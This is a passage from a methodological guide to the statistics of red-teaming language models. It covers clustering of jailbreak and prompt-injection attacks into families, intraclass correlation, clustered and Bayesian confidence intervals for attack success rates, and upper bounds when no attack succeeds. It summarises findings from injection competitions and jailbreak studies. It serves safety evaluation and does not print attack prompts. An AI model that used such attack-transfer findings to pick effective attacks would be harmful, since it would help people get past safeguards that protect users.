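Both crowdworkers and competition entrants contribute very unevenly. Ganguli and colleagues got most of their attacks from a small share of their workers. They also estimated how effective each worker was with a mixed model, a regression that gives every worker a personal baseline (a random intercept) and assumes that these baselines follow a bell curve. The regression also adjusted for how harmful the worker's stated plan was, which crowdwork platform the worker came from, and the size and safety training of the model under attack. Some workers were clearly more effective than average and others clearly less effective.

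The paper's main comparisons between models still held after this adjustment. That is fairly reassuring, because the researchers had assigned testers to models at random, so no model should have faced all the best attackers. But this supports only the differences between models, and the success rate itself could still have been quite different with another 324 testers, particularly if the few dozen most prolific ones had been replaced.

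Participation in Dziemian and colleagues' indirect prompt injection competition was just as uneven. The top 50 of its 464 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts, of submissions and of successes. The paper reports a success rate of 4.82% against tool-using agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Under the ordinary formula, an interval that narrow requires about 90,000 independent attempts, far more than a few dozen people can produce by reworking their best ideas.

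Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants spread their effort unevenly over models and scenarios. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. Some made many attempts with a single strategy, and the researchers kept these attempts because they saw no clearly right way to thin them out. They conclude that the absolute rates don't measure how secure a model would be in real use.

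They do think the ranking of models still holds, for three reasons. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160. Models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. And the order of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated.

These reasons help, but not equally. Similar head counts don't guarantee that the most skilled people spent similar time on each model. The stable order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same prolific participants may have produced both the early and the late data. A follow-up provides a better check. The researchers reran up to 2,679 successful attacks on every model, so they all faced nearly the same attacks. The Claude models were again the most robust family, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, did better than at least two others in the rerun.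 The ranking therefore looks trustworthy for the broad order of the models but not for their exact positions.

### Sorting attacks into groups

It is much easier to record how attacks are related when testers write them than to reconstruct it afterwards. For each attack, the log should list the tester, the time, the goal, any template used, and any earlier attack the tester edited to make it. For an automated attacker, it should list the search run and the starting prompt. An analyst can then trace each attack back to its earliest ancestor and group attacks with the same ancestor into a family.

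The next step is to remove exact duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each attack and dropped repeats that had the same model and scenario. Exact copies can be very common, as they were in the LLMail-Inject challenge. If the team deliberately sent a prompt several times to measure the model's randomness, it should average those tries instead of discarding them. It should also count the copies it removes, in case it later wants to weight attacks by how often people use them. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this step would remove none of the 60 attacks in the running example.

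To find shared templates, the analyst can replace the harmful request in each prompt with a blank and compare what remains. Long passages that match nearly word for word usually come from a common template. This works well when attackers changed only the request, but badly when they also paraphrased the template.

For paraphrases, analysts use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

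similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 for unrelated ones. The analyst links every pair of attacks whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and each set of attacks that the links join, directly or through others, becomes a group. Mathematicians call these sets connected components.

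Both competitions used this method with the same embedding model. The organizers of the 2025 agent competition set the threshold at 0.9 and looked only for links between successful attacks on different goals. They found groups of near-identical attacks that worked across at least five goals and two models. Dziemian and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 and found five groups of successful attacks that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group held 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the five groups, including the largest, each came from a single person. The fifth came from nine people, so grouping by tester would have missed the connection between its attacks.

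These researchers wanted to find widely effective templates, so it made sense to group only the successes. A team measuring dependence also has to group the failures, because it can't tell from successes alone whether attacks in the same group have more similar outcomes than other attacks do.

No similarity threshold is right for every dataset. In three of Dziemian and colleagues' five groups, the average similarity between members was only 0.83 to 0.85, so a threshold of 0.9 would have cut many of the links and might have split the groups. A low threshold can group attacks that have little in common. If attack 1 resembles attack 2, and attack 2 resembles attack 3, all three end up in one group even when attacks 1 and 3 are dissimilar, and a longer chain can put half the dataset in one group. It is best to try several thresholds, such as 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and see how the number of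 groups changes. If the number hardly changes over part of that range, the groups found there are probably real.

Someone then has to read them. One way to score a grouping is the silhouette, which for each attack compares its average distance a to the rest of its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A silhouette near 1 means that an attack clearly belongs in its group, and one near 0 means that it lies on the border between groups. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, the highest average silhouette for any method that assigned every template to a group was 0.122. Groups of attack templates based on embeddings can therefore have very unclear borders, so an analyst should read the attacks before accepting the groups. A person can read all the attacks if there are 60, but if there are thousands, the most useful ones to check are the pairs just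 above and just below the threshold, along with a sample from each large group. The reader shouldn't see which attacks succeeded, because they may be tempted to group the successes together, which would create the agreement that the analyst is trying to measure.

### Estimating the intraclass correlation

Once the attacks are grouped, the analyst can estimate ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two attacks from the same group. The standard method, analysis of variance, compares how much success rates vary between groups with how much outcomes vary within them.

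Suppose there are k families with m attacks each. Write pᵢ for the success rate of family i and p for the overall rate. The between-family mean square is

MSB = m × Σ(pᵢ − p)² / (k − 1),

and the within-family mean square is

MSW = m × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (k(m − 1)).

In the running example, k is 12, m is 5 and p is 0.25. Two families have a success rate of 1, one has 0.8, one has 0.2 and eight have 0. The squared distances from 0.25 add up to 1.93, so MSB is 5 × 1.93/11, or 0.877. For MSW, families where all five variants have the same outcome contribute 0 and the two mixed families contribute 0.16 each, so MSW is 5 × 0.32/48, or 0.033.

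If families made no difference, the two mean squares would be about equal on average. When they do make a difference, MSB is larger, because it picks up m times the variance between families in addition to the variance within them. Subtracting MSW and dividing by m isolates the between-family variance, and ρ is that variance as a share of the total. After some rearranging,

ρ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1) × MSW).

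For the example this gives (0.877 − 0.033)/(0.877 + 4 × 0.033), or about 0.84.

A ρ of 0 means that variants of one idea agree no more often than chance predicts, and a ρ of 1 means that they always agree. The estimate can come out slightly negative, which usually means that ρ is close to zero. A value of 0.84 is very high. If one attack in a family succeeds, the chance that another variant also succeeds is p + ρ(1 − p), or 88%. If the first attack fails, the chance is p(1 − ρ), or 4%. If the attacks were independent, both chances would be 25%.

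Real families rarely have equal sizes. With N attacks in total and mᵢ in family i, the analyst computes the mean squares from the individual outcomes in the usual way, with N − k as the divisor for MSW, and replaces m in the formula for ρ with

m₀ = (N − Σmᵢ²/N) / (k − 1).

This is a kind of average family size, and it is well below the ordinary average when one family dominates. Families with a single attack add nothing to MSW. In the earlier example of one template with 40 successful variants and 20 unrelated attacks, the formula gives a ρ of exactly 1, but all the evidence of agreement within families comes from one family.

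#### A high ρ doesn't mean the groups are right

ρ can stay almost constant while the groups change completely, so we cannot use it to identify the correct grouping. The following table shows four ways to regroup the 60 attacks of the running example. The first row imitates an overly strict similarity threshold, which splits every family into a group of three and a group of two. In the two mixed families, the one variant that differs from the rest falls in the smaller group.

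| Grouping | Number of groups | Attacks per group | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each family split in two | 24 | 2 or 3 | 0.86 |
| By family | 12 | 5 | 0.84 |
| By family, with A's three families merged | 10 | 5 or 15 | 0.83 |
| By tester | 4 | 15 | 0.86 |

An analyst who used the first grouping would correctly find strong agreement inside the groups, but would then treat all 24 groups as separate even though many of them come from splitting one idea in two. Dependence widens the error bar more when the groups are larger and when ρ is higher. The next section combines group size and ρ in a number called the design effect.

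### Families inside testers, templates across goals

The last row of the table is about whether family or tester matters more. In the running example, each family belongs to exactly one tester, so families are nested within testers. Nesting lets the analyst split the variation between families into differences between testers and differences between families from the same tester.

The second part has its own mean square, which compares each family's success rate with the average for its tester:

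5 × Σ(family rate − tester's rate)² / (12 − 4).

Tester A's families have rates of 1, 1 and 0.8 around an average of 0.933, and B's have 0.2, 0 and 0 around 0.067. The squared distances from these averages add up to 0.053, with C and D contributing nothing to the sum. The mean square for families is therefore 5 × 0.053/8, or 0.033, which equals the within-family mean square. Once the tester is known, the family adds no information about whether an attack will work, so two of A's attacks from different families agree as much as two from the same family.

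The outcomes of the 12 families in this dataset cluster by tester, even though the families look separate in the text, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence. The safest unit for an error bar is the tester, which leaves only four units. When clusters are nested, an analyst can account for every link by using the largest cluster as the unit, provided that the testers worked independently of one another.

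When clusters are crossed, grouping outcomes by one shared factor leaves the groups linked to one another. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the experiment with the automated attack PAIR uses 100 harmful requests, three persuasion templates and three limits on the number of conversation rounds. It tries every request with every template at every limit, giving 900 outcomes per target model. Two outcomes may share a request, a template or both. Grouping by request gives 100 groups that all contain the same three templates, and grouping by template gives three groups that all contain the same 100 requests.

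A mixed model can handle this by giving each request and each template its own random intercept, as Ganguli and colleagues did for testers, and estimating how much variance comes from each. The model can't make up for a shortage of templates. Adding another thousand requests would show more precisely how well these three templates work, but would provide almost no information about how a fourth would do. If the team cares only about these three, it can report a separate success rate for each, and the requests are then the only source of dependence it has to account for.

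Red-team data often mix the two structures. Private templates are nested within the tester who uses them, while goals cross both testers and templates because everyone attacks the same list. A small team probably can't fit a full model to such data, but it can compute ρ separately by family, by tester and by goal to see which grouping has the strongest agreement.

### What this procedure can miss

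Embeddings mostly capture wording and subject matter, while a model may respond to the trick a prompt uses. Two testers can use the same trick in different languages, or in stories about different subjects, and the similarity between their prompts may fall below any sensible threshold. Prompts that use different tricks sometimes look alike because they contain the same long request.

Comparing descriptions of the attacks can help with both problems. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model name up to eight strategies in each submission, then embedded the descriptions of the strategies instead of the attacks. Clustering these embeddings produced nearly 1,000 clusters, which another model and a manual check reduced to 27 strategies. When they labeled the attempts with these strategies, the average attempt used about four. An attack can therefore belong to several families, and putting each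 attack in only one is a simplification. The labels also depend on a language model's judgment, so they need checking as much as the embedding groups do.

Outcomes can reveal links between attacks that their wording doesn't show. Tester A's three families are worded differently, yet nearly every attack in them works. The analyst should ask A what the ideas have in common, and may learn that all three exploit one weakness. Using outcomes is fine at this stage because the aim is to find groups that the first pass wrongly kept apart. But the analyst should merge families only if the explanation supports it, not merely because their attacks succeeded.

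The estimate of ρ is uncertain with so few families. Recalculating it with each of the 12 left out in turn gives values from 0.77, without one of A's two perfect families, to 0.91, without B's mixed family. This range understates the uncertainty because A's other families are still included each time. Almost all the evidence for strong dependence in this dataset comes from tester A. Leaving out all three of A's families removes 14 of the 15 successes, and ρ for the remaining nine families is exactly zero.

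The problem is worse when the system is well defended. If only one of the 60 attacks succeeds, the formula gives a ρ of zero whichever attack it is, because there is no second success to compare it with. If none succeeds, both mean squares are zero and ρ is undefined. A zero or missing ρ from such data is not a sign of independence. The team would do better to try a range of plausible values, taken from other datasets with similar templates and testers, and see how much its conclusions change.

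## Putting an interval on the success rate of a fixed system

The team in the running example measured a success rate of 25% from 60 attacks, and outcomes within attack families are strongly correlated, with ρ at about 0.84. The interval depends on both the success rate and ρ. It helps to treat the attacks as independent at first, because the methods for clustered attacks are adapted from those for independent attacks.

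### Intervals for independent attacks

The normal interval, which earlier gave 14% to 36% for these attacks, is

p ± z √( p(1 − p)/n ),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Its main flaw is that it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be some way from the target rate. If no attack succeeds, the standard error is zero and so is the width of the interval, as if 60 failures had proved that the system can't be broken. With one, two or three successes in 60, the lower limit is negative.

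Wilson's interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the target rate. It contains every rate θ that lies within z√(θ(1 − θ)/n) of the observed rate. Solving for θ gives

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

For 15 out of 60, the interval is 16% to 37%. Its limits always stay between 0 and 1, and its width is still sensible when p is 0.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the probability of each count directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which 15 or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 15 or fewer would. The interval runs from 15% to 38%. The beta-binomial interval is Bayesian. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every target rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Updating that prior on the data gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 15 and 1 + 45. The middle 95% of this distribution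 runs from 16% to 37%, which matches Wilson's interval to the nearest percentage point.

The choice among these four hardly matters with 60 attacks and a rate of 25%, but it matters more with fewer attacks or more extreme rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared the methods by simulation. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval. The simulation drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate. At 100 items, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

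The normal interval does worse on smaller datasets, partly because they are more likely to contain no successes or only successes. In either case, the interval shrinks to a single point and misses the true rate. When all true rates are equally likely, all possible numbers of successes are too, so this happens in half of datasets with 3 items, 2 in 11 with 10 items, and 2 in 31 with 30 items.

The ordinary bootstrap also covered too little in these simulations. The Wilson and beta-binomial intervals came close to 95% at every size, while Clopper-Pearson tended to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated models that do mostly well or mostly badly, and the Bayesian intervals still generally covered at least as well as the normal ones. This is relevant to red teaming because a well-defended system has a rate near zero, which a flat prior may match poorly. Wilson's interval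 is a good default for independent attacks, and standard software calculates it.

Even a correct interval can be wider than readers expect. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only a subset, in one case 40. With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

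Beyer and colleagues also measured variation that no such interval includes. They ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several reasonable implementations that differed in details such as the chat template (the text that marks where the user's message begins and ends) and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% without a system message. All the attacks in one run share an implementation, so the team can't tell from the scatter among them how much the rate depends on it. The team should fix these details in advance and report them.

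### How clusters widen the standard error

Suppose the attacks form families of m attacks each, and two attacks from the same family have outcomes with correlation ρ. The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted in both orders. Each attack contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 others in its family. Adding these up over n attacks and dividing by n² gives

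variance of the rate = p(1 − p)/n × ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ ).

The last factor is the design effect. In the running example it is 1 + 4 × 0.84, or about 4.3, so the standard error is about √4.3 ≈ 2.1 times as large as the formula for independent attacks gives. Dividing the 60 attacks by the design effect gives an effective sample size of about 14, meaning that they provide about as much information on the target rate as 14 independent attacks would.

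The analyst can also skip ρ and use the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for language-model evaluations:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − p)(yⱼ − p) ).

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, yᵢ is 1 if attack i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different attacks in the same cluster. A pair adds to the variance when both attacks succeeded or both failed, so the formula needs no assumption about how strong the agreement is or whether it is equal in all families.

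An almost identical version is easier to do by hand. It uses the difference between each family's number of successes and the number expected at the overall rate, which is 1.25 for a family of five. The two families with five successes are 3.75 above expectation, the family with four is 2.75 above, the family with one is 0.25 below, and the eight with none are 1.25 below. The squares of these twelve differences add up to 48.25. Dividing the square root of that sum, 6.95, by the 60 attacks gives a standard error of 0.116, compared with 0.056 if the attacks were independent.

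The same calculation shows how much the grouping matters. The four groupings compared in the previous section had almost the same ρ, but their clustered standard errors are 8.7 points with each family split in two, 11.6 by family, 18.1 with A's families merged, and 19.8 by tester.

Red teams often translate one request into several languages. Miller gives a comparable case in MGSM, a mathematics test of 250 questions that each appear in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, accounting for clustering by question made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so with ten attacks per cluster, even moderate agreement within clusters can nearly double the standard error. Miller advises evaluators to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which in the running example means "60 attacks in 12 families by 4 testers".

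### Why twelve families are too few for the usual formula

With a standard error of 0.116, going 1.96 standard errors either side gives an interval from 2% to 48%, which is still a little too narrow. First, the calculation measures the families' distances from their own average, and they tend to be closer to that average than to the target rate. Multiplying the variance by 12/11 corrects for this and raises the standard error to 0.121. Second, an estimate of scatter from 12 families is itself uncertain, so the multiplier should come from the t-distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, which gives 2.20 instead of 1.96. The corrected interval runs from −2% to 52%.

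For families of equal size, this is exactly the textbook t-interval for an average, with the 12 family success rates as the data. The negative limit comes from the same problem as before. The interval is symmetric, but success rates near zero have a lopsided distribution.

Using Wilson's formula with the effective sample size in place of n avoids the negative limit. With p = 0.25 and n = 14, the interval is about 10% to 51%. A more cautious version that also includes the factor 12/11 and the t-multiplier gives 8% to 56%. Both intervals are easy to calculate, but they are approximate because Wilson's formula assumes independent successes and 14 is itself an estimate.

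Treating the four testers as clusters gives a t-interval of −48% to 98%. The interval is wide because one tester's success rate is 93% while the others are at or near zero, and because the multiplier for four clusters is 3.18. The cautious version of Wilson's formula gives 2% to 85%, which is still too wide to exclude most possible success rates.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the harm from ignoring the dependence between attempts. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many variants of each question from a template. The variants from one template resemble a family of attacks, with a ρ of about 0.74. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time, from many templates or few, and repeated each kind of draw 1,000 times.

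| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage if problems are treated as independent | Coverage if whole templates are resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

All these intervals were meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time. The ones that assumed independence had about the same width in every row, although the actual spread of the estimates more than tripled. With ten templates, they missed the true rate about half the time. Resampling whole templates reduced the miss rate to 15%, still well above the intended 5%.

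Economists have long known this problem, and the standard survey of it is *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* by Cameron and Miller (2015; a different Miller). In their later lecture slides, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), they warn that the usual intervals contain the true value too rarely when clusters are few, and sometimes even when there are many. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) faced the problem in *GYROval* while building a test of cultural values in language models. They cite about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. For 11 to 20 clusters, they put the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12%, which corresponds to nominal 95% intervals that contain the true value 88% to 92% of the time. The running example has 12 families, and few red teams have close to 50 testers.

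Teams that combine a small hand-labelled sample with an automated judge's verdicts face the same difficulty. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tests this combination in simulations on video frames, where frames from the same broadcast resemble one another. Intervals computed without accounting for this similarity covered the true value in 25% to 54% of runs. Accounting for it raised coverage to between 93% and 95%, except in a setting with few labelled broadcasts, where coverage was 88%.

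### Competing remedies

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller about the clustered standard error. They simulated clustered test questions and found that intervals built from it contained the true value too rarely when the dataset was small. Only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every dataset size they tried.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different numbers of clusters. Miller demonstrates the correction on three tests with between 250 and 1,045 clusters, and it is sound at that scale. A red-team dataset with a dozen families is closer to the simulations. The clustered standard error is therefore a good way to check whether clustering matters, but a poor basis for the final interval when there are few clusters.

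#### A Bayesian model of the families

Bowyer and colleagues propose a model that gives each cluster its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), whose mean is the target rate θ. The parameter d controls how much clusters differ, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 1/(d + 1). When d = 1, ρ is 0.5, and when d is near zero, the attacks in any given cluster either nearly always work or nearly always fail.

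To fit the model, the analyst draws many pairs of θ and d from their priors, calculates how probable the observed counts are under each pair, and resamples the pairs in proportion to those probabilities. The interval is the middle 95% of the resampled values of θ. Unlike the effective-sample-size method, this method accounts for uncertainty about ρ.

The model had an advantage in the simulations because the data were generated from the same model and priors. The success rates of real families may not follow a beta distribution. With very few clusters, the priors also affect the result considerably, and a flat prior on θ assigns a 50% probability to a rate above 50% before any attack is sent. A team should try a second prior that favours low rates and report both intervals if they differ much.

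#### Resampling clusters

The cluster bootstrap draws 12 families at random from the 12 observed, with replacement, calculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. It keeps the variants of an idea together, so it avoids the main fault of the ordinary bootstrap. Chandrahas (2026, *evalci*) provides it in a free Python package and recommends it over the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals when items are correlated.

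Resampling clusters works poorly when there are few of them, as the table above showed for ten templates. Another of Qiu's experiments used 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software projects. Resampling projects gave 82% coverage with four projects, 53% with two, and 0% with one. With a single project, every resample contains the same tasks, so the interval has no width.

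The wild cluster bootstrap often does better. In the simplest version, the analyst picks a candidate value for the target rate and subtracts it from each family's success rate. If the candidate is right, and positive and negative differences are about equally likely, randomly flipping the signs of some differences should often produce an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. The interval consists of all candidates for which at least 5% of the sign patterns produce such an average.

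Twelve families allow 4,096 sign patterns, which is enough, but four testers allow only 16. Two of those 16, the observed pattern and its mirror image, are always as extreme as the observed result, so the share can't fall below 2 in 16, or 12.5%. With four testers, the method therefore never rejects any candidate at the 5% level, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 100%.

Here are the results of these methods for the running example.

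| Method | Clusters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, attacks treated as independent | none | 16% to 37% |
| Clustered standard error × 1.96 | 12 families | 2% to 48% |
| Clustered standard error with 12/11 and t | 12 families | −2% to 52% |
| Wilson at the effective sample size | 12 families | 10% to 51% |
| Bayesian cluster model | 12 families | about 10% to 50% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 12 families | about 3% to 50% |
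| Wild cluster bootstrap | 12 families | 0% to 50% |
| Clustered standard error with 4/3 and t | 4 testers | −48% to 98% |

The methods that use families all give an upper limit of about 50%, but their lower limits differ. Only four of the 12 families contain any successes, so there is little evidence on how rare successful ideas might be in the population. The choice of cluster affects the interval much more than the choice of method.

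#### Mixed models

A mixed model can include families and testers together. It typically takes the form

log-odds of success = μ + (tester effect) + (family effect),

where both effects follow bell curves centred on zero.

In such a model, the success rate implied by μ is that of a typical tester with a typical family, which can be far from the average rate. If μ is −3 and the combined effects have a standard deviation of 3, the typical rate is 5%, but the average over all testers and families is about 19%, because a minority of combinations succeed most of the time. The target rate is usually the average, so the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over the bell curves.

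Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, applied a Bayesian mixed model to a red-teaming study. They sent 363 attack scenarios to four models, in English and Spanish and with and without images, and collected 52,272 ratings of the responses. The mixed model has a separate effect for each scenario and each of the 18 raters, so the number of ratings doesn't make the results look far more certain than 363 scenarios can justify.

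But 26 red teamers wrote the scenarios, and the model doesn't include an effect for the writer. If some writers were much better than others, or reused ideas, the intervals are too narrow for a claim about attacks that other people would write. Nine raters also judged each response, and the model doesn't include an effect for the individual response, so a single unlucky answer can count as several pieces of evidence. Adding both effects would be straightforward with 26 writers. With four testers, as in the running example, a mixed model can't estimate the spread between testers well, and its interval depends heavily on the prior for that spread.

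#### Borrowing information from earlier data

All of these methods estimate the differences between families from the families in the dataset. Suppose one idea in ten always breaks the model and the others never work. A team with 12 families has a 28% chance of missing every idea that works. If it does, its observed rate and clustered standard error will both be zero, and the correction factor of 12/11 will leave the standard error at zero.

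Qiu suggests estimating ρ from other data, such as an earlier evaluation, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. With ρ estimated from a pilot on 15 unrelated questions, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the mathematics test, even with only ten templates. A red team could use its previous exercises in the same way if they had similar testers and a similar number of variants per idea.

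The method worked less well for best-of-16 scores. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu thinks this may be partly because the pilot was too small to estimate ρ for these scores. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot. Teams that report best-of-K success rates should therefore estimate ρ from the best-of-K outcomes and treat the widened interval as a minimum.

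### When the families are the whole population

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017; final version 2023) argues that, for an average, the need to adjust depends on how the sample was drawn, and in particular on whether the population contains clusters that the sample doesn't. It argues against the rule, implied by many textbooks, that an analyst should adjust whenever outcomes within clusters are correlated.

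They demonstrate this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 clusters. A treatment helps in half of the clusters and does equal harm in the other half, and the sample is a random 1% of the population. The clustered standard error for the treatment effect is 0.100, while the ordinary one is 0.004. The ordinary one is right because the sample includes about a thousand people from every cluster, so there is no uncertainty about which clusters were drawn. The sample alone isn't enough to determine which standard error is right, because the same data could have come from a study that picked 100 clusters out of many thousands.

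This case arises in red teaming when a team has a fixed list of attacks to defend against. Suppose the 12 families are the 12 jailbreak templates that a company has decided to block, and it wants the average success rate over these 12, with equal weight for each. No other family belongs to the population. The only uncertainty is about how well other variants of the same templates would work, and the standard error comes from the variation within families:

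√( 0.033 / 60 ) = 0.024.

This is less than half of the 0.056 from the independent formula. That formula is therefore wrong in both cases, too small if the 12 families stand for many others and too large if they are all that matters. (The 0.024 is itself optimistic, since a family with no successes in five tries contributes no variance, though some of its variants may well work.)

There are also cases in between. If the population contains T families and the team tested a random 12 of them, the variance is

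(1 − 12/T) × 0.169/12 + 0.033/60,

where 0.169 is the variance of the true success rates between families and 0.033 is the variance within them. The factor 1 − 12/T removes the share of the between-family uncertainty that the team has eliminated by testing those families.

| Families in the population | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12, all tested | 2.4 points |
| 15 | 5.8 points |
| 24 | 8.7 points |
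| Unlimited | 12.1 points |

Such corrections can matter a great deal. When Qiu left them out, the predictions of how much the scores would scatter were off by 13% to 35%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, similarly separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The report estimates each separately. A red-team report could likewise give one interval for "these 12 templates" and another for "ideas like these".

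Teams can easily abuse this option, because declaring the families to be the whole population makes the interval much narrower. The claim can then cover only those families. A standard error of 2.4 points supports a statement about the 12 listed templates but not about a thirteenth.

The same reasoning helps with the choice between families and testers. Cameron and Miller describe a consensus in favour of larger clusters, until having too few becomes a concern. Abadie and colleagues object that clusters can be too large, which makes intervals needlessly wide even in big samples. If a red team's testers represent other attackers, the tester is the right cluster, even though the interval is nearly useless with only four testers. Switching to families because the result looks better would answer a different question.

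Differences between harm categories add nothing to the uncertainty if the team always includes the same number of attacks from each category, because the mix doesn't vary from one exercise to the next. A calculation with categories as clusters will still show a high ρ if success rates differ greatly between, say, fraud and self-harm. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems sorted into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Intervals that assumed independence covered the true score 58% of the time when each draw used problems from only 12 of the combinations, and 99% of the time when the mix was fixed, even though the variation between the combinations was the same in both cases.

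### When no attack succeeds

A well-defended system may resist every attack. The observed success rate, the ordinary and clustered standard errors, and the rate in every bootstrap sample are then all zero. The team can still calculate an upper bound by finding the highest true success rate at which it would be reasonably likely for all the attacks to fail.

If the target rate is θ and the attacks are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

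upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 attacks it is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 5%. (Software that reports a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives 6.0% instead, because it allows only 2.5% on each side.)

The bound depends only on n, so it is very sensitive to what counts as an independent attack. If the variants of an idea always share the same outcome, the team has seen 12 independent failures, not 60, and the bound is 22%. If all of a tester's attacks share the same outcome, the team has seen four, and the bound is 53%. A team that reports "no successes in 60 attacks" may therefore be unable to rule out that half of all attackers would succeed.

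The truth probably lies between these extremes, and the team needs a value of ρ from other data to estimate where. With families of five and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is 20, which gives a bound of 14%. The beta distribution from the Bayesian cluster model gives 11% for the same ρ, so using the effective sample size is somewhat cautious here.

The judge can also miss successes. If it detects only 80% of them, 60 independent attacks with no recorded success give a bound of 4.9%/0.8, or 6.1%. Reading all 60 responses by hand would take an afternoon and remove most of this doubt.

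## Choosing between k-fold and leave-one-out when a defence is fitted to the attacks

The intervals in the previous section are for a fixed system. If a team fits a detector to its 60 attacks, it needs cross-validation to estimate the detector's evasion rate from the same attacks. It also has to choose k, the number of parts, or folds, to split the data into. A larger k gives less bias. The traditional advice is that it also gives more variance, but statisticians dispute this.

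This section assumes that the attacks are independent. Those in the running example are not, so this section uses a different example. A team has 60 attacks, each built by a different tester from a different idea, and 60 harmless prompts sampled from ordinary use.

### How the two procedures work

To cross-validate its detector with ten folds, the team takes these steps.

1. Shuffle the attacks and deal them into ten folds of six. Do the same with the harmless prompts.
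2. Set the first fold aside and fit a detector to the other 54 attacks and 54 harmless prompts. Use only these 108 prompts to choose the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a prompt.
3. Run the detector on the six attacks and six harmless prompts in the first fold, and record which ones it flags.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other nine folds, with a new detector each time.
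5. Divide the number of attacks that got through by 60 to get the evasion rate, and the number of harmless prompts flagged by 60 to get the false-alarm rate.

If 12 attacks got through, the evasion rate is 20%. The team needs the false-alarm rate as well, because a detector that flags everything has an evasion rate of zero.

In leave-one-out, each fold is a single prompt. The team fits 120 detectors, each to 119 of the prompts, and tests each detector on the prompt left out. There is only one way to divide the data into single prompts, so a second run gives the same answer unless the fitting is random.

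If a team holds out only one group of attacks, its estimate will rest on very few attacks. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, describes a 2003 experiment in which Hawkins and colleagues fitted regression models to chemical data, 100 examples at a time. They compared several estimates of R², the share of variation that a model explains, with its true value. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 for leave-one-out, 0.18 for a single held-out set of 50 examples and 0.50 for a held-out set of ten.

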